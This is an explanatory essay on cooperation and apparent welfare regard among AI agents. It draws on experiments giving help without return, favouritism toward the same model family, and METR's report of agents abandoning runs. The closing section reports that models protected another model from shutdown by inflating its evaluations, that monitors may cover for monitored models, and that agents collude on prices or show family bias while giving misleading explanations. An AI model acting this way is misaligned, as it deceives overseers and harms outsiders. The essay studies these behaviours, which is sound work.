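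A third change hid other agents' revenues, public messages and the agent's own earlier notes. GPT-5 Mini completed 49 per cent more tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed 15 per cent fewer. Seeing others' earnings may have encouraged some models to compete, but the change hid three things at once, so the cause is uncertain.

Capability had only a slight positive correlation with tasks completed (0.16), although the paper's title suggests that more capable models cooperate less. The weaker o3-mini did better than o3, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than the weaker Flash. Eight models are too few to establish a general relationship.

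The experiment shows that being told to help is not enough for every model, even when the helper loses nothing by helping. The same agents dealt with each other for 20 rounds, so the experiment can't show that the models that did share were helping unconditionally. One Gemini 2.5 Pro agent answered requests first "to build goodwill", which sounds more like helping in the hope of a later return.

### When the partner has nothing to give back

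*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, November 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, comes closer to testing help without a return. It defines welfare regard as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm others, for the others' own sake. The study tested five models (Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) in seven environments, in which a model might manage another agent, share resources with it, monitor its conversations or design experiments on it.

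Two of the environments resemble a donation game in which the recipient can never repay. In one, an agent has just enough computing capacity to run its own six batches of software tests, while a second agent has twelve much smaller batches and no capacity. The first agent can clear all twelve by giving up the capacity for one and a half of its own batches. In the other environment, an agent has the budget to buy the six items on its list, while a second agent needs eight cheap items and has no money. If the first agent pays for all eight, it must give up at least one of its own six.

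In the next table, the figures are the percentage of sessions in which the agent gave.

| Giver | Gave computing capacity | Gave money |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86 | 8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 88 | 19 |
| Kimi K3 | 98 | 4 |

Most of the models gave nearly every time in one environment but seldom in the other, where the gift was money, although a return was impossible in both. The ratio of the giver's loss to the recipient's gain can't explain the difference. Counted in items, that ratio was at least as favorable for money, with one lost for every eight gained.

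The instructions probably explain the difference between the two environments. The prompt about computing capacity told the agent to do what the situation called for, while the one about money told it to complete its assigned purchases. In the computing environment, Claude's giving rose to the maximum when it was responsible for allocating capacity among all the agents, and fell to almost nothing when it was responsible for its own service. Much of this help therefore seems to depend on what the agent thinks its job is.

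Claude gave computing capacity to another Claude Opus 4.8 agent in 75 per cent of sessions and to other models in 26 per cent. The researchers switched the labels in the purchasing environment to find out whether Claude was responding to the name or to the partner's behaviour. Claude gave to partners labelled Claude in 55 per cent of sessions and to those labelled GPT-5.5 in 21 per cent. The partner's actual model made no significant difference.

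This is closer to the help between relatives that Hamilton's rule describes than to reciprocity, since neither partner could repay. It also isn't unconditional. In one session, Claude reasoned that "both parties are effectively me". Gemini 3.1 Pro also favoured its own family on average, mainly when it managed a subagent or met a struggling peer. Grok gave less help to other Grok agents, partly because those agents seldom asked for it.

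In another test, Claude had to choose between continuing its own task and abandoning it to help a struggling agent. It continued its task when the other agent's message showed no distress or moderate distress, but was very likely to help when the distress was high or extreme. The prospect of a return doesn't explain this difference, because a distressed agent is no more able to repay than a calm one.

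Claude also monitored conversations in which one agent insulted another. If it stepped in, other conversations would go unreviewed. In three of the six conversations tested, Claude always intervened when this left at most one other conversation unreviewed, but did so only 48 per cent of the time when it left 30 and 18 per cent when it left 200. In the other three, it intervened at least 80 per cent of the time, however many conversations went unreviewed.

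Cassel and colleagues stress that they measure apparent regard, because they can't show that concern for the recipient caused the help. A model might instead be avoiding text that sounds distressed, copying human manners, or assuming that both agents share a goal. Comforting a subordinate is especially ambiguous, because a manager needs its subagent to finish the work. Claude comforted an insulted subagent in 69 per cent of episodes, and Grok did so in 1 per cent. In 91 per cent of the episodes with comforting messages, the manager also told the subagent to ignore the insults, which may have been a way to keep it working.

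Overall, Claude showed apparent regard 38 per cent of the time and the others 27 to 32 per cent. This ranking also depends on the mix of environments, because Claude comforted the most but gave the least computing capacity. Claude models judged the comforting messages, while the figures for giving come straight from the system's records.

The study didn't vary whether the partner could repay or had defected earlier. A simple extension would be to run the purchasing environment twice, once as it is and once with a second round in which the other agent holds the budget. Any extra giving in the second version would measure reciprocity.

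### Agents that gave up their own runs

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work alone shared their findings, and some gave up their own runs to help others, according to an investigation by the research organisation METR that Mother Jones reported. Sharing a finding could be ordinary reciprocity, since other agents can share theirs in return, but an agent that gives up its run has stopped and can't receive anything.

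Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University, offers three possible explanations in i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026). He stresses that these are hypotheses and that nobody should assume the agents feel solidarity.

One possible explanation is that the agent complies under persuasion. Developers train models to be agreeable, so an agent may give in when others keep pressing it. Rubin points to an agent that doubted whether giving up its run was worthwhile but agreed after repeated encouragement. Consistent with this, Buyl and colleagues found that a friendly conversation made models easier to persuade. But pressure doesn't always work. In Cassel and colleagues' purchasing environment, GPT-5.5 yielded in only 3 per cent of sessions, and in one session it repeated the same refusal every turn as the other agent grew more insistent. Compliance also doesn't explain why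 the other agents wanted the sacrifice.

Another explanation is that models learned self-sacrifice from human writing, which is full of examples. This is probably part of the reason, but the same argument could explain almost any behaviour. Human writing is also full of bargaining, for example, and o3 bargained when sharing was free. Since all these models learned from large amounts of human text, the text alone can't easily explain why they behave so differently from one another.

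Rubin's remaining explanation is that the agents shared rewards in training. An agent rewarded for the group's result may learn to value the others' payoffs as much as its own. It should then give up its run whenever the others gain more than it loses, and encourage others to do the same. This explanation seems the strongest of the three because it accounts for both the sacrifice and the persuasion. Confirming it would still require evidence of how OpenAI trained these agents. Shared rewards also don't reliably make agents work for the group, as the blank outputs in ReMA showed.

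Cassel and colleagues mention two further possibilities. Agents that regard the whole group as themselves would not see the loss of one run as a sacrifice. Alternatively, each agent may act on a commitment it would have been willing to make in advance. Suppose a rule requires one of ten agents, chosen at random, to give up a run worth 1 so that the other nine gain 0.5 each. Before the choice, each agent expects to gain 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.35 from the rule, so even a selfish agent would accept it.

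Researchers could separate some of these explanations by training one copy of a model on individual rewards and another on shared rewards, then giving each the chance to sacrifice a run, with and without encouragement from others. If encouragement matters most, the result would favour compliance as the explanation. If only the copy trained on shared rewards gives up its run without encouragement, shared rewards would be the better explanation.

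### How cooperation can harm outsiders

The donation game includes only the payoffs of the agents that play it. Suppose that each act of help also reduces an outsider's payoff by 4. With b = 3 and c = 1, two agents that help each other gain 2 each per round, while outsiders lose 8 in total. The conditions for cooperation do not include this loss, so repeated meetings, good reputations and shared rewards can sustain harmful cooperation just as well as useful cooperation.

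When two sellers' agents cooperate to keep prices high, the sellers' customers pay more. July's incident harmed an outside company, Hugging Face.

Cooperation is also a problem when one model monitors another, because the check fails if the monitor covers for the other model. Cassel and colleagues cite research in which all eight frontier models tested acted to protect another model from shutdown, sometimes by inflating its evaluations. They note that their own study doesn't establish whether welfare regard makes such collusion more likely.

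An operator can discourage harmful cooperation by penalizing it. If each harmful act carries an expected penalty of p, the condition for direct reciprocity becomes w ≥ (c + p)/b. With w = 0.9, an expected penalty above 1.7 stops tit-for-tat from sustaining the exchange. The operator has to detect the harm first, which is difficult when all the agents involved benefit from hiding it.

Generosity can be unfair to outsiders even without collusion. Cassel and colleagues give the example of a lender's agent that offers better terms to customers' agents from its own model family. Customers who use other models lose out, and the lender may never learn why. In the purchasing environment, Claude usually explained giving to partners labelled as Claude as maximising efficiency, and refusing partners with other labels as focusing on its own task. An operator who read only these explanations could miss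 the preference, but could find it by switching the labels and keeping everything else the same.
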